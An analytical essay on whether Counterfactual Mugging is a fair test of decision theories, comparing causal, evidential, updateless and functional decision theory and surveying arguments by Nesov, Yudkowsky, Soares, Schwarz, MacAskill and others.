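# Is Counterfactual Mugging a Fair Test of Decision Theories?

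## The problem and how the main theories answer it

Counterfactual Mugging is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of which choices are rational for someone with given beliefs and aims. An honest and reliable predictor asks a person for $100 because a coin has landed tails. Had the coin landed heads, the predictor would have paid the person $10,000 if it had predicted that they would hand over the $100 on tails. Decision theorists use the case to distinguish between their theories, because some of the leading theories recommend paying and others recommend refusing. Some theorists think the case exposes a fault in the theories that recommend refusing, while others think it is unfair to those theories.

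The *Timeline of decision theory* dates the case to 19 March 2009, when Vladimir Nesov posted it on LessWrong, a forum that the writer and researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky had started the month before. The idea seems to have been circulating already, since a commenter under the post pointed out that the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had credited much the same case to Joshua Von Korff in 2007.

### Nesov's case

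In *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Nesov describes a visit from Omega, a stock character in this literature that predicts people's choices and never lies. Omega tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and is asking her for $100 because the coin came up tails. It adds that on heads it would have given her $10,000, but only if she would have paid on tails. On heads, Omega would not have needed to ask her, because it can predict what she would have done on tails.

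Nesov adds several stipulations, each of which rules out an easy answer. Omega is honest and does not twist words, so the agent cannot refuse on suspicion. Her choice affects nothing else in the world, so she cannot pay for the sake of her reputation. The offer also never recurs. If it did, paying would make sense even under a theory that considers only effects, because it would improve her chance of getting $10,000 in the next round, according to LessWrong's wiki entry on the problem.

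The agent also had no warning. With warning, she could have signed a contract with a third party to forfeit $1,000 if she refuses to give Omega the $100. After tails, paying would then cost her $100 and refusing would cost $1,000, so she would pay. Theorists generally agree that someone who can bind herself in advance should do so. They disagree about the agent who first hears of the game after the toss, when only her reasoning, which Nesov calls her "ritual of cognition", determines whether she pays.

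Nesov's last stipulation, made in a postscript, is that the coin is deterministic and gives the same result in the overwhelming majority of worlds. Without it, an agent might pay for the benefit of another self who really collects the reward, because on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics every outcome of a quantum event happens in some world. With the stipulation, the probability of one half describes only the agent's ignorance before the toss.

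Two further terms help with the sums. A *branch* is one of the ways the coin could have landed, with what follows from it. A *policy* is a rule that fixes what an agent does for each thing she might observe. Only one observation in this game calls for a choice, so she has two policies to compare: pay if Omega asks, or refuse if Omega asks. Before the toss, their expected values are:

- Paying: 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950
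- Refusing: 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $0 = $0

Once she knows that the coin landed tails, paying is worth −$100 and refusing is worth $0.

The first sum does not require Omega to be a perfect predictor. If Omega predicts payers and refusers correctly with the same probability *p*, a payer expects 0.5 × (*p* × $10,000 − $100) and a refuser expects 0.5 × (1 − *p*) × $10,000. Paying has the higher expected value whenever *p* exceeds 50.5 per cent. The second sum does not depend on Omega's accuracy.

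### Causal and evidential decision theory

According to causal decision theory (CDT), an agent should choose the act whose causal effects have the highest expected value. MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, write the quantity to maximise as E[U | do(D = d), Obs]. This is the expected utility U, given what the agent has observed, if an outside intervention set her decision D to the act d. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causation, changes only what is causally downstream of the act. If she hands over $100, the only effect is that she loses the money, because the coin has already landed and no act of hers will make Omega pay. She therefore compares −$100 with $0 and refuses.

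Evidential decision theory (EDT) conditions on the act instead of intervening on it. An agent should choose the act that gives the highest expected value when she conditions on performing it and on what she has observed, E[U | D = d, Obs]. *Can you control the past?* describes this as the act whose performance would be the best news. An EDT agent who has seen tails also refuses to pay. Her willingness to pay is excellent evidence about what Omega would have predicted on heads, but she is already conditioning on tails, so that evidence has no bearing on how much money she has. The news that she pays is just the news that she is $100 poorer.

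Both theories are *updateful*, meaning they value acts by the probabilities the agent holds after her latest observation. As a result, what she does conflicts with what she would like to have arranged, a pattern economists call dynamic inconsistency. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* explains how this conflict depends on timing. Suppose Omega scans the agent and simulates the copy. A CDT agent who can commit herself before the scan will commit to paying, because her commitment affects what the simulated copy does. If the chance to commit comes after the scan, she declines even before she learns how the coin fell, because she can no longer influence the copy. An EDT agent will commit at any time before she sees the coin, provided she takes her decision as evidence of what the copy does, which the usual set-up assumes but EDT does not guarantee. Once they see the coin, both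 agents refuse to pay.

Plain EDT recommends keeping the money, but either of two changes makes it recommend paying. The first is to drop the observation from the formula and evaluate policies, which turns EDT into updateless EDT, a separate theory in MacDermott and colleagues' taxonomy. The second is to let the agent suspect that she might be the copy inside Omega's simulation, which can lead CDT agents to pay as well.

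### Updateless and functional decision theory

Updateless decision theory (UDT) is a family of theories that began with Wei Dai's forum post *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009), five months after Nesov's post. An *updateless* agent picks the policy that is best according to the probabilities she held before the observation, then takes the action that policy assigns to what she sees.

Dai used Nesov's case as his first example and wrote it as a short program, described here with Nesov's labels because Dai swaps heads and tails. The agent starts with $100. On tails, the program runs her decision algorithm on the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if the output is to give the money. On heads, it runs Omega's prediction of the algorithm on the same input, "tails", and adds $10,000 if the predicted output is to give the money. The algorithm's output on "tails" therefore affects what the agent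 receives on both heads and tails. If Omega is accurate, an agent whose algorithm pays ends with $0 or $10,100, an average of $5,050, while one whose algorithm refuses ends with $100 either way. Paying averages $4,950 more, which matches Nesov's figure, and the UDT agent pays.

She never sets the probability of heads to zero in this calculation. She still responds to evidence, because a policy can prescribe different acts for different observations. In another of Dai's examples, an agent forecasts the colour of each ball drawn without replacement from an urn of five red and five white balls. The policy with the best expected score is to state the proportion of red among the remaining balls, which is also what an agent who updated in the ordinary way would do. The two approaches differ only when what an agent does after one observation affects what she gets after another.

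In Dai's first version, the agent chose each act separately using the prior probabilities, but he soon found a flaw in this. Suppose someone shows the agent a coin and offers her $10 or $20, but pays nothing if her choice differs from the one she would have made had the coin landed the other way. An agent who evaluates each act separately may settle on $10, depending on what she expects of her counterpart. Choosing a whole policy at once fixes this, because she then takes $20 however the coin lands. The fix makes no difference in Counterfactual Mugging, which involves only one choice. A harder problem is deciding from which earlier state of belief an agent should evaluate policies. *Can you control the past?* favours moving beyond CDT but calls the answer "extremely unclear".

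Functional decision theory (FDT) reaches the same answer starting from causal reasoning. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, ask the agent to choose as if she were setting the output of her decision function everywhere it is computed, including inside a predictor. They compare this to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must agree on 6,288 + 1,048 although neither affects the other. It makes little sense to imagine one calculator giving a different answer while the other's answer stays the same. Similarly, an FDT agent does not imagine changing her choice while an accurate prediction of that choice stays the same.

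Yudkowsky and Soares state their main formula for single acts but say in a footnote that they prefer a version that ranges over policies. In the mugging, an agent using that version compares two outputs of her decision function, "pay on tails" and "refuse on tails". Switching from one to the other changes her act in the tails branch and Omega's prediction in the heads branch. Once she sees how the coin landed, she knows which part of the policy to carry out, but she still counts both branches, each with a weight of one half. The expected value of paying is therefore $4,950 higher than that of refusing.

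Both changes are needed to get this result. An agent who chose among policies but valued them by her beliefs after seeing tails would still value paying at −$100 and refusing at $0. MacDermott and colleagues treat FDT as a combination of two separable ideas, updatelessness and a "logical" notion of causation on which a decision function affects all of its instances. They also describe an updateful FDT, which keeps only the logical notion of causation and whose agents would refuse to pay Omega.

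Timeless decision theory, an earlier relative of FDT, also supports cooperation between two agents who reason alike but does not solve the mugging. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) represents the decision-maker as a computational process whose results can correlate with those of other processes, which is enough for that cooperation. According to Nesov, it is not enough in the mugging because the theory coordinates an agent with her other instances only in worlds that her observations still permit. After tails, none of those worlds contains the agent for whom the coin landed heads, so she has no one to coordinate with. Under UDT, as Nesov describes it, the agent sets aside the one bit of information that distinguishes the two branches, finds the best joint strategy for both, and then restores the bit to learn what to do. In 2009, Yudkowsky listed the mugging among the problems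 that timeless decision theory could not solve.

### Newcomb's problem, and what the mugging adds

Much of the argument over Counterfactual Mugging comes from an older one about Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. An agent may take two boxes, A and B, or only B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor who has been right 99 per cent of the time has already put the million in B if and only if she predicted that the agent would take only B.

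A CDT agent takes both boxes because her act cannot change whether B is full, and taking the other box as well adds $1,000 either way. An EDT agent takes only B because one-boxing is strong evidence that B is full. She expects $990,000 from taking one box and $11,000 from taking both. An FDT agent also takes only B, reasoning that the prediction depends on the same decision function as her act.

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss a version, which they credit to Gary Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills B if and only if she predicts that the agent will leave A behind *on seeing both boxes full*. EDT agents, like CDT agents, now take both boxes when both are full, because they see a choice between $1,001,000 and $1,000,000. An FDT agent still leaves the $1,000. If the agent would take both boxes on finding B empty, this policy has an expected value of $990,010,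 compared with $11,000 for always taking both.

The first two columns of verdicts below come from MacDermott and colleagues. The last applies their formulas to the mugging.

| Theory | Newcomb, opaque box | Newcomb, transparent boxes | Counterfactual Mugging |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT (updateful) | one box | two boxes | refuse |
| CDT (updateful) | two boxes | two boxes | refuse |
| Updateful FDT | one box | two boxes | refuse |
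| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | pay |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | pay |
| FDT (updateless) | one box | one box | pay |

The entry for updateless CDT assumes that Omega's prediction is a causal effect of the agent's policy. UDT recommends paying. Whether it is closer to evidential or functional decision theory is disputed, but the answer does not matter here.

The last two columns split the theories in the same place, but the two cases differ in who ends up worse off. With a perfect predictor, someone disposed to take both transparent boxes never finds the $1,000,000 there, so she leaves with $1,000 while the one-boxer leaves with $1,000,000. In Nesov's case, Omega asks refusers for $100 exactly as often as it asks payers. When the coin lands tails, the refuser leaves $100 richer than the payer, and both know that the coin did not land on the side that brings the reward.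 LessWrong's entry on the mugging calls Newcomb's problem "all-upside" for updateless agents and the mugging "mixed-upside", because the mugging's benefit goes to another possible self.

Nesov ended his post by asking whether giving up $100 for a purely counterfactual benefit is an example of winning, the forum's favourite standard for a theory of rationality. Refusing forgoes an expected $4,950 if calculated before the toss, but saves $100 if calculated after it. A fair problem is roughly one where the payoff depends on what agents do and not on how they reason, but this doesn't immediately settle the matter because the two kinds of theory define fairness differently. According to Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, an updateless theorist counts a problem as fair when the payoff depends on the agent's behaviour given any observation, whereas an updateful one admits only behaviour given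 the observations she actually made. This leaves open whether a recommendation to refuse Omega counts against the theory or against the test.

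## The case that the test is fair

Defenders of Counterfactual Mugging agree that some problems prove nothing about the theories that do badly in them. For example, a predictor could fine anyone who follows a particular theory, and losing money to it would not be a sign of bad reasoning. But they deny that Omega is such a predictor, because its payment depends on whether the agent would hand over $100 when asked, not on her reasons.

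### What defenders mean by "fair"

In their paper on FDT, Yudkowsky and Soares informally define a problem as fair if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour "in the dilemma at hand". They illustrate what this excludes with two mind readers. One gives $1,000,000 to an agent if and only if she follows EDT, so the prize depends on her theory, not her behaviour. The other gives $1,000,000 to an agent who would take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, although she isn't facing that problem. An FDT agent gets nothing from either, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't think this counts against FDT.

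Proponents of functional decision theory (FDT) concede that no theory can do best in every problem. They hope instead for one that matches or beats its rivals in every fair problem, and they say they have not been able to construct an intuitively fair problem in which FDT loses. They also admit that nobody has yet defined fairness precisely.

Yudkowsky's wiki entry *Fair problem class* (2017) uses slightly different wording, and the difference matters for the mugging. Under its definition, a problem is fair if payoffs depend only on agents' "choices and policies" and not directly on their algorithms. For example, a problem that pays $10 for choosing X and nothing for choosing Y is fair. It would be unfair if it paid the $10 only to agents who chose X because X comes before Y in the alphabet, and nothing to agents who chose X because they wanted the money.

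This alphabetical agent appeared in the debate as early as 2008, in Yudkowsky's *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality*. He imagines a being who rewards people for listing their options in English and picking the last one alphabetically, but gives nothing to people who pick the same option for another reason. He points out that Newcomb's predictor responds only to the choice she expects, not to the reasons for it.

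Yudkowsky and Soares use a similar character, a follower of "alphabetical decision theory", to answer the complaint that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational people. Many causal decision theorists make this complaint, including the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz in his 2018 review of their paper. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an agent may have no say in which decision procedure she runs, but it is much harder to argue that she has no say in what she does.

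### From acts to policies

The 2017 definitions grew out of a more careful discussion in Yudkowsky's 2010 paper on timeless decision theory. He calls a problem "decision-determined" if agents who make the same decision receive the same payoff, whichever algorithm they used to decide. Theorists assume this whenever they draw up a payoff table, because the rows list decisions. Nobody would accept a table as an argument for some theory Q if Q's followers received $1,000,000 and CDT's followers received $1,000 whatever either group did.

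A record of past results cannot establish that a problem is decision-determined. Yudkowsky imagines two vaccines. Vaccine A makes everyone ill for a week, while vaccine B makes people ill for a month or a day, depending on which of two genotypes they have. By coincidence, everyone who has ever taken B had the genotype that makes them ill for a month. Everyone who made the same choice therefore got the same result, even though the outcome depends on genes as well as choices.

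For this reason, Yudkowsky applies his test to the mechanism, meaning all the steps that produce the payoff. No step may depend on any property of the agent except the sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces in the past or future of the problem. Newcomb's problem passes because its mechanism depends only on the agent's choice, first when the predictor decides whether to fill box B and again when she takes her boxes. The mechanism may also involve chance. If the predictor is right only 90 per cent of the time, some one-boxers will find an empty box, but the mechanism still treats all one-boxers alike.

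He contrasts this with a narrower class, "action-determined" problems, in which the mechanism depends only on acts the agent has already performed. No agent can do better than a CDT agent on these. Newcomb's problem is not action-determined, because the predictor responds to a choice the agent has not yet made.

Adding policies and algorithms gives four classes. The last column applies the wording of the 2017 wiki entry.

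| The payoff depends on | Example | Action-determined? | Decision-determined? | Fair if policies count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The act the agent performs | $10 for choosing X, nothing for Y | yes | yes | yes |
| The act as someone predicts it | Newcomb's problem, opaque box | no | yes | yes |
| The whole policy, including acts in branches that do not occur | Counterfactual Mugging | no | not by the letter | yes |
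| The algorithm itself | $10 for choosing X, but only for alphabetical reasons | no | no | no |

Each criterion admits every problem that the narrower ones admit. Only the widest admits Counterfactual Mugging, because the payoff on heads depends on what the agent would have done on tails. Her policy determines her payoff in both branches, and the rules don't mention how she arrived at that policy.

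### Changing the reasons and keeping the behaviour

One way to check that Omega does not reward a particular theory is to replace one agent with another who behaves the same way for different reasons. Suppose three people would all pay on tails:

- One follows UDT and pays because paying has the higher expected value across both branches.
- One has promised her father to honour the losing side of any bet she would have been glad to accept, and she thinks of Omega's game as such a bet. The promise has to be this general because Nesov's agent gets no warning of the game.
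- One hands over money whenever a stranger asks politely, and does no sums at all.

Omega predicts that each of them would pay, so all three have the same expected gain of $4,950 before the toss, although only one of them has worked it out. Likewise, a CDT agent who refuses because paying can't bring her any money does exactly as well as a miser who refuses and has never heard of decision theory.

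The alphabetical agent also pays, because "pay" comes before "refuse", and Omega treats her just as it treats the UDT agent. A different predictor might ask everyone for $100 on tails but give the $10,000 on heads only to people who would have paid for alphabetical reasons. The alphabetical agent's prospects would be the same with this predictor. The UDT agent would behave as she did before and still lose $100 on tails, but she would get nothing on heads. To win this predictor's prize, she would have to choose alphabetically instead of following UDT, whereas Omega gives its prize to anyone who would pay.

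The check assumes that Omega's accuracy doesn't depend on how an agent reasons. Suppose Omega predicts people who reason explicitly with 99 per cent accuracy but people who act from habit with only 60 per cent. The UDT agent then expects 0.5 × (0.99 × $10,000 − $100) = $4,900, while the habitual payer expects 0.5 × (0.6 × $10,000 − $100) = $2,950. The two would behave identically, but their expected payoffs would differ because of how they think.

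Yudkowsky found a flaw of this sort in Newcomb's problem as Nozick first published it. Nozick said in a footnote that the predictor leaves box B empty if it expects the agent to decide by tossing a coin, so someone who takes only B because of a coin toss does worse than someone who takes only B after deliberating. Yudkowsky repairs the problem by assuming that the predictor is equally reliable for all agents, however they decide. *Counterfactual Mugging* contains no exception like Nozick's. Nesov stipulates that Omega can work out what the agent would do if asked, which is enough to make the three payers equal.

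A commenter on the philosopher Richard Chappell's forum post *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* (2010) describes timeless and updateless decision theory in the same terms, as suited to situations in which the world responds to what an agent would do and not to why she would do it. Swapping the agents shows that Omega's game does not respond to an agent's reasons. The swap does not settle whether a fair problem may respond to what an agent *would* do in circumstances that never arise.

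### The branch where the agent does nothing

When the coin lands heads, the agent has no decision to make and need not know that a game is going on. In Newcomb's problem with an opaque box, the predictor also acts on a forecast, but every agent then makes the choice that the forecast was about, so an observer could check whether the predictor was right. No one could check this on heads in the mugging, because the choice that Omega predicted never takes place.

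Taken literally, Yudkowsky's 2010 criterion excludes the mugging. He allows the mechanism to refer only to "decisions that the agent does definitely face at some point", and an agent who gets heads never faces the decision to pay. Yudkowsky added this limit to reassure readers that his criterion was less permissive than it sounded. He argued that a decision-determined problem uses no more information about an agent than an action-determined one, since her choices settle the outcome in both. This is not true of the mugging, because an agent who gets heads makes no choices, yet her payoff still depends on whether she would have paid on tails. The limit also suits timeless decision theory, which Yudkowsky was defending and which could not solve the mugging.

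The phrase "in the dilemma at hand" is ambiguous in a similar way. If the dilemma is the whole game, starting with the coin toss, then paying on tails is behaviour in that dilemma, and Omega is fair. If the dilemma starts only once the coin has landed, an agent who would have paid on tails but gets heads receives $10,000 for behaviour in a different one. Omega would then resemble the mind reader who rewards people for what they would do in Newcomb's problem when they are not playing it.

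The wiki entry's phrase "choices and policies" removes the ambiguity, because a policy specifies what an agent does after every possible observation. But a critic can say that this wording already favours one side. CDT does as well as any theory on action-determined problems, timeless decision theory was designed for decision-determined ones, and UDT chooses whole policies. If a fair problem is defined as one that rewards agents according to their policies, we should expect a theory that picks the best policy to do well on fair problems. The critic can add that an agent who has seen tails is choosing between two acts, and that nobody has shown why she should be judged on her whole policy.

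### How defenders can answer

The ambiguous phrase, "the dilemma at hand", is the easiest part to deal with, because Yudkowsky and Soares show what they mean by it in an example straight after defining fairness. A blackmailer can run a program that will publish damaging information, costing the victim $1,000,000, unless the victim sends $1,000. The blackmailer is a perfect predictor and runs the program only if she expects the victim to pay. CDT and EDT agents would pay, so they receive the blackmail letter and lose $1,000. An FDT agent would refuse, so she never receives the letter and loses nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares count this as a success for FDT, although it depends on how the agent would respond to a letter that never arrives. That makes sense only if "the dilemma at hand" includes branches that do not occur.

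They also consider a blackmailer who makes mistakes. Suppose the probability that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay is 0.0009. Refusing then costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average, still less than the $1,000 that a payer loses. An FDT agent therefore refuses even after receiving the letter, although she knows that refusing will now cost her $1,000,000. Much like the payer in Nesov's case, she accepts a loss in the branch she is in because her policy does better on average.

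A critic who excludes the mugging because its payoff depends on a choice that may never arise must also exclude the blackmail case and Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes. In the transparent version, a two-boxer finds box B empty because of what she would have done had she found it full. Some critics will be happy to exclude both cases. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper considered a similar variant, in which the agent learns that she has the million before she decides whether to take the extra thousand, and they thought it absurd to leave the thousand behind.

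Parfit's hitchhiker is harder to dismiss. Yudkowsky calls it the best intuitive justification he has heard for taking dispositions into account. A driver finds someone stranded in the desert. Rescuing her would cost him $20 in food and petrol, and he will do it only if he expects her to pay him $100 once she is safe. She cannot lie convincingly, so he can tell whether she would pay. If she would not, he leaves her there, and she never gets to decide whether to pay. The driver only wants to make a profit and has no interest in testing her rationality or in her theory of choice.

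Yudkowsky grants that the case is less clear with real drivers, because how people reason may affect how readily they blush. But he treats the problem as decision-determined if the driver is an ideal predictor, even though a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never faces the decision, so he evidently did not apply his own criterion strictly.

Defenders still need to explain why the heads branch is part of the same problem as the tails branch, when the mind reader's prize for two-boxing is not part of Newcomb's problem. Their best explanation is that Omega tells the agent how the branches are connected, whereas an agent in Newcomb's problem has no reason to think that a mind reader elsewhere is paying people to take both boxes.

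Suppose she did know that a fair coin will decide whether she plays Newcomb's problem or meets the mind reader, and that both predictors are perfect. Someone who would take only one box in Newcomb's problem expects 0.5 × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × $0 = $500,000. Someone who would take both expects 0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $500,500. A UDT agent who knew these rules would therefore take both boxes. The prize would no longer put her at a disadvantage, because she could take it into account. Comparing policies therefore doesn't favor any particular act, such as taking one box or paying Omega, because the best policy depends on the rules of each game.

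The charge that the wider definition suits UDT applies equally to the narrower one, which suits CDT. Yudkowsky compares CDT to a key that fits the lock of action-determined problems. If fitting a theory is a reason to distrust a definition, it is a reason to distrust both. The wider definition at least includes every problem on which CDT does well, since a payoff that depends only on an act also depends only on a policy.

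Yudkowsky also points out that CDT still gives advice when applied to Newcomb's problem, which is outside the class of problems it handles best. It recommends taking both boxes. Similarly, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing Omega in the mugging. A theorist who endorses that advice has to defend it, and cannot also say that the problem lies outside her theory's scope.

These replies make a good case that Omega does not discriminate between theories, but they do not show that refusing to pay is a mistake. Yudkowsky argues that an agent loses nothing by taking dispositions into account, because on action-determined problems she will do exactly what a CDT agent does, but she can lose $100 in the mugging.

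Yudkowsky describes an ideal agent, Gloria, who works out the payoff, or the gamble, that goes with each type of decision and picks the best. In a fair problem, these payoffs are the same for all agents, however they decide. But the mugging has two sets of payoffs that meet this condition, one for the whole game, which favours paying, and one for what remains after tails, which favours refusing. A refuser can therefore agree that Omega treats everyone alike and still maintain that, once she has seen tails, only the payoffs after tails should guide her.

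## The case that it rewards a disposition and not a good choice

Someone who refuses to pay Omega can cite a long-held philosophical view that a choice can be rational even if the people who make it end up poorer. Philosophers developed this view in response to a taunt about Newcomb's problem, in which one-boxers tend to leave with $1,000,000 and two-boxers with $1,000. One-boxers ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Gibbard and Harper answered in 1978, and David Lewis used the taunt as the title of a paper in 1981. Their answer is roughly that a predictor who pays people for an irrational choice she expects them to make will enrich irrational people, but the choice is still irrational.

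Some readers take two-boxers to mean that Newcomb's predictor rewards irrationality. *Success-First Decision Theories* (Greene 2018) points out that this would be false and offers a more modest reading, on which the predictor rewards people she expects to take one box, a choice two-boxers consider irrational. Critics of counterfactual mugging need to make the same distinction. Omega pays anyone who would hand over the $100, whatever her reasons, so it does not reward bad reasoning. Critics claim that Omega rewards a disposition and that acting on it is a mistake.

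### The disposition and the act

Chappell's *Desirable Dispositions and Rational Actions* separates the question of which dispositions are good to have from that of which acts are rational. He adapts a story from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Tom, who always carries out his threats, threatens to blow up himself and his neighbour Joe unless Joe shines Tom's shoes. Joe does so, then takes a pill that makes him ignore all threats. Tom can see the change and leaves him alone, until one day Tom slips up and threatens him again. Joe ignores the threat, and the bomb goes off. Taking the pill was sensible, but ignoring a real bomb was still a terrible decision.

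Chappell was responding to Yudkowsky's principle that a rational person should "never end up envying someone else's mere choices". Yudkowsky applied it to a dialogue by the philosopher James Joyce, in which Rachel takes both boxes and Irene takes one and gets rich. Rachel could have taken one box too, so if she envies Irene, she envies only a choice. Chappell replies that Rachel doesn't envy Irene's choice. She would like the predictor to expect her to take one box, and she would then take both.

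Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, explain the causal theorist's position in terms of rooms. Among people who walk into a room where box B is empty, two-boxers leave with more money than one-boxers. The same is true when box B is full. One-boxers usually walk into better rooms, but a causal theorist thinks this is irrelevant to what anyone should do once inside.

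Yudkowsky's side has a fair answer to this. If the predictor is rarely wrong, Rachel can almost never have Irene's disposition without also making Irene's choice, so the million almost always goes to people who actually leave the $1,000 behind.

### Nobody who pays Omega gains from it

That answer is not available in the mugging. Payers are still $4,950 richer than refusers on average, so they too can ask the refusers why they aren't rich.

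But none of the people who got rich handed over any money, because Omega never asked them for it, and everyone who did hand over $100 is $100 poorer. Nesov's payer knows that her $100 buys nothing, whereas even in the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, the agent who leaves the $1,000 behind goes home with a million and can think of the $1,000 as the price of the million.

Yudkowsky's principle now seems to favour refusing. A payer and a refuser who have both seen tails had the same options and the same information, and the payer is $100 worse off. If she envies the refuser, she can only be envying the refuser's choice. After heads, a refuser might envy a payer's $10,000, but neither of them has made a choice. A defender of paying could restate the principle to forbid envying another agent's policy, but that would be a different principle, because Yudkowsky appealed to something Rachel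 could have done on the spot.

### Blackmail and Bomb

Schwarz makes much the same complaint about blackmail in *On Functional Decision Theory*, the referee report he published in 2018. Suppose someone has committed an indiscretion that would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer demands a single payment of $1 to keep quiet. The blackmailer is extremely good at predicting who will pay, though not infallible. The victim is certain that she will never face a similar situation again, so refusing would not deter anyone else. FDT recommends refusing, because people who would refuse rarely get blackmailed. Schwarz calls this insane, because the victim is already being blackmailed and can't choose not to be.

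Refusing can still be the better policy on average, as with Yudkowsky and Soares's fallible blackmailer. Schwarz doesn't put a figure on ruin, but if it costs $1,000,000 and the blackmailer approaches everyone who would pay, FDT recommends refusing as long as she wrongly approaches fewer than one refuser in a million. A refuser she does approach still loses $1,000,000 to save $1.

A commenter on the report objected that FDT agents seldom get into this position, so they come out ahead overall. Schwarz agrees that selfish FDT agents often do better than selfish CDT agents on average across a population. He prefers to ask which theory gives better results across a wide range of decision problems, however the agents came to face them, and he thinks CDT generally does better by that measure. He admits he can't prove his measure is the right one, and that neither side can show from neutral premises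 whether the victim should pay the $1.

He suggests that changing what an agent cares about can also give her the benefits of refusing blackmail. A CDT agent who is too proud to give in will refuse to pay, and blackmailers will learn to avoid her. Similarly, a CDT agent who would rather lose $100 than feel ashamed of refusing Omega will pay on tails and collect $10,000 on heads. So a willingness to pay need not come from UDT or FDT. But this doesn't help an agent who cares only about money, and that is the agent the theories disagree about.

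The philosopher William MacAskill makes the sacrifice much larger in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). In his case, Bomb, an agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put the bomb in Left if and only if she expected the agent to take Right. The predictor is wrong only once in a trillion trillion times, and she left a note saying she expected the agent to take Right.

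FDT recommends taking Left, because an agent who would do so almost always finds it empty and saves $100. By this reasoning, Left is the better policy unless she values avoiding the fire at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks the recommendation breaks a basic rule he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: an agent who is certain what each act will bring should choose the one that brings the most utility. Paying Omega after tails breaks this rule too. The loss from paying is trivial next to burning to death, but far more common, because the coin lands tails half the time.

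Abram Demski, who researches these theories, replied under MacAskill's post that a decision problem needs a "construction", a specified way of putting agents into the situation. He would judge an agent by how well she does across everything the construction can produce. By that standard, taking Left is the best policy in Bomb, and paying is the best policy in the mugging, where the construction is a coin toss followed by Omega's rules. The standard is clear, but MacAskill would reject it because it counts outcomes that the agent knows did not happen.

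Another commenter noticed that MacAskill's description of Bomb doesn't say whether the simulated agent saw a bomb in Left. If she saw none, the real agent can infer from seeing the bomb that the predictor has made a mistake, and UDT recommends taking Right. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) specifies that Omega predicts what the agent will do when she sees the bomb. The mugging doesn't have this ambiguity, because Omega predicts what the agent would do if asked to pay after tails.

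### Whether the agent can be sure the coin landed tails

Guaranteed Payoffs applies only to an agent who is certain of her situation. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems*, posted on LessWrong in August 2025, argues that the agent in Bomb can't be certain, because she would see the same things whether she was the real person or the predictor's simulation. If she is the simulation, taking Left doesn't kill her, and it means the real Left box will be empty.

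The post compares the mugging to a case it calls Identical Rooms. Omega tosses a coin, puts someone to sleep in one of two identical rooms depending on the result, and gives her a pill that makes her forget what just happened. When she wakes, she can take a box that contains $10,000 if the coin landed heads and a $100 fine if it landed tails. Taking the box is worth $4,950 on average. It makes no sense to ask what she should do given that the coin landed tails, because she has no way of knowing that it did. The post argues that Nesov's agent is in the same position, because if the coin had landed heads, Omega would be simulating her, and the simulated Omega would be telling her that it landed tails.

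This works only if Omega makes its predictions by running a simulation that the agent can't tell from real life. One commenter pointed out that a predictor might instead study the agent's brain. She would then have little reason to doubt that she was real, but FDT would apparently still recommend taking Left. In 2020, Schwarz answered a similar argument from a reader by saying that he was sure he was the real version of himself and that nothing he did could make him hypothetical. In *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), Bentham's Bulldog adds that a selfish agent inside a simulation would have no reason to care how much money the person outside receives.

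If the agent does care about that person, suspecting that she is the simulation can lead her to pay even if she follows CDT, so the argument doesn't support UDT or FDT over CDT. The argument also doesn't settle what an agent should do when she is certain that the coin landed tails, which is the case where philosophers such as MacAskill object to paying.

Bentham's Bulldog describes another case in which the benefit has already arrived. A predictor puts everyone to sleep and wakes only those whom it expects to cut off one of their own legs thirty years later, for no benefit. Its predictions are 99.9 per cent accurate. FDT recommends cutting off the leg, even though an agent who has been awake for thirty years can't make it any likelier that she woke up. Most people will find this absurd, but the agent has at least had thirty years of waking life because of her disposition, whereas the payer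 who sees tails in counterfactual mugging has gained nothing from hers.

### Equal opportunities

In *Poor one-boxers* (2012), Schwarz had already questioned whether wealth is a good guide to rationality. He imagines a pensioner who cares only about the money she can spend today. Each morning she receives an ordinary payment. A psychologist whose predictions are about 99 per cent accurate then studies her brain and offers her two boxes. The transparent box contains $10. The opaque box contains $100 if he expects her to take only that box, and nothing if he expects her to take both. Her ordinary payment is $1,000 if she took both boxes the day before and $100 if she took only one.

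An EDT agent takes only the opaque box, because today's ordinary payment has already arrived and she doesn't care about tomorrow's. She has $200 on most days and $100 when the psychologist predicts wrongly, an average of $199. A CDT agent takes both boxes and has $1,010 on most days and $1,110 when the psychologist predicts wrongly, an average of $1,011. One-boxers usually object that two-boxers end up poorer, but in this case that objection applies to one-boxers.

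Schwarz thinks this taunt would be unfair, because the two-boxers took both boxes for an extra $10 and the $1,000 happened to follow. He thinks the usual taunt is unfair too. In a Newcomb problem with these stakes, one-boxers mostly choose between $100 and $110, while two-boxers mostly choose between nothing and $10. Two-boxers are poorer because they get worse options, not because they choose badly among them. Lewis had conjectured that nobody could reverse Newcomb's problem so that it rewarded two-boxers, and Schwarz claims only that his scheme comes close to doing so.

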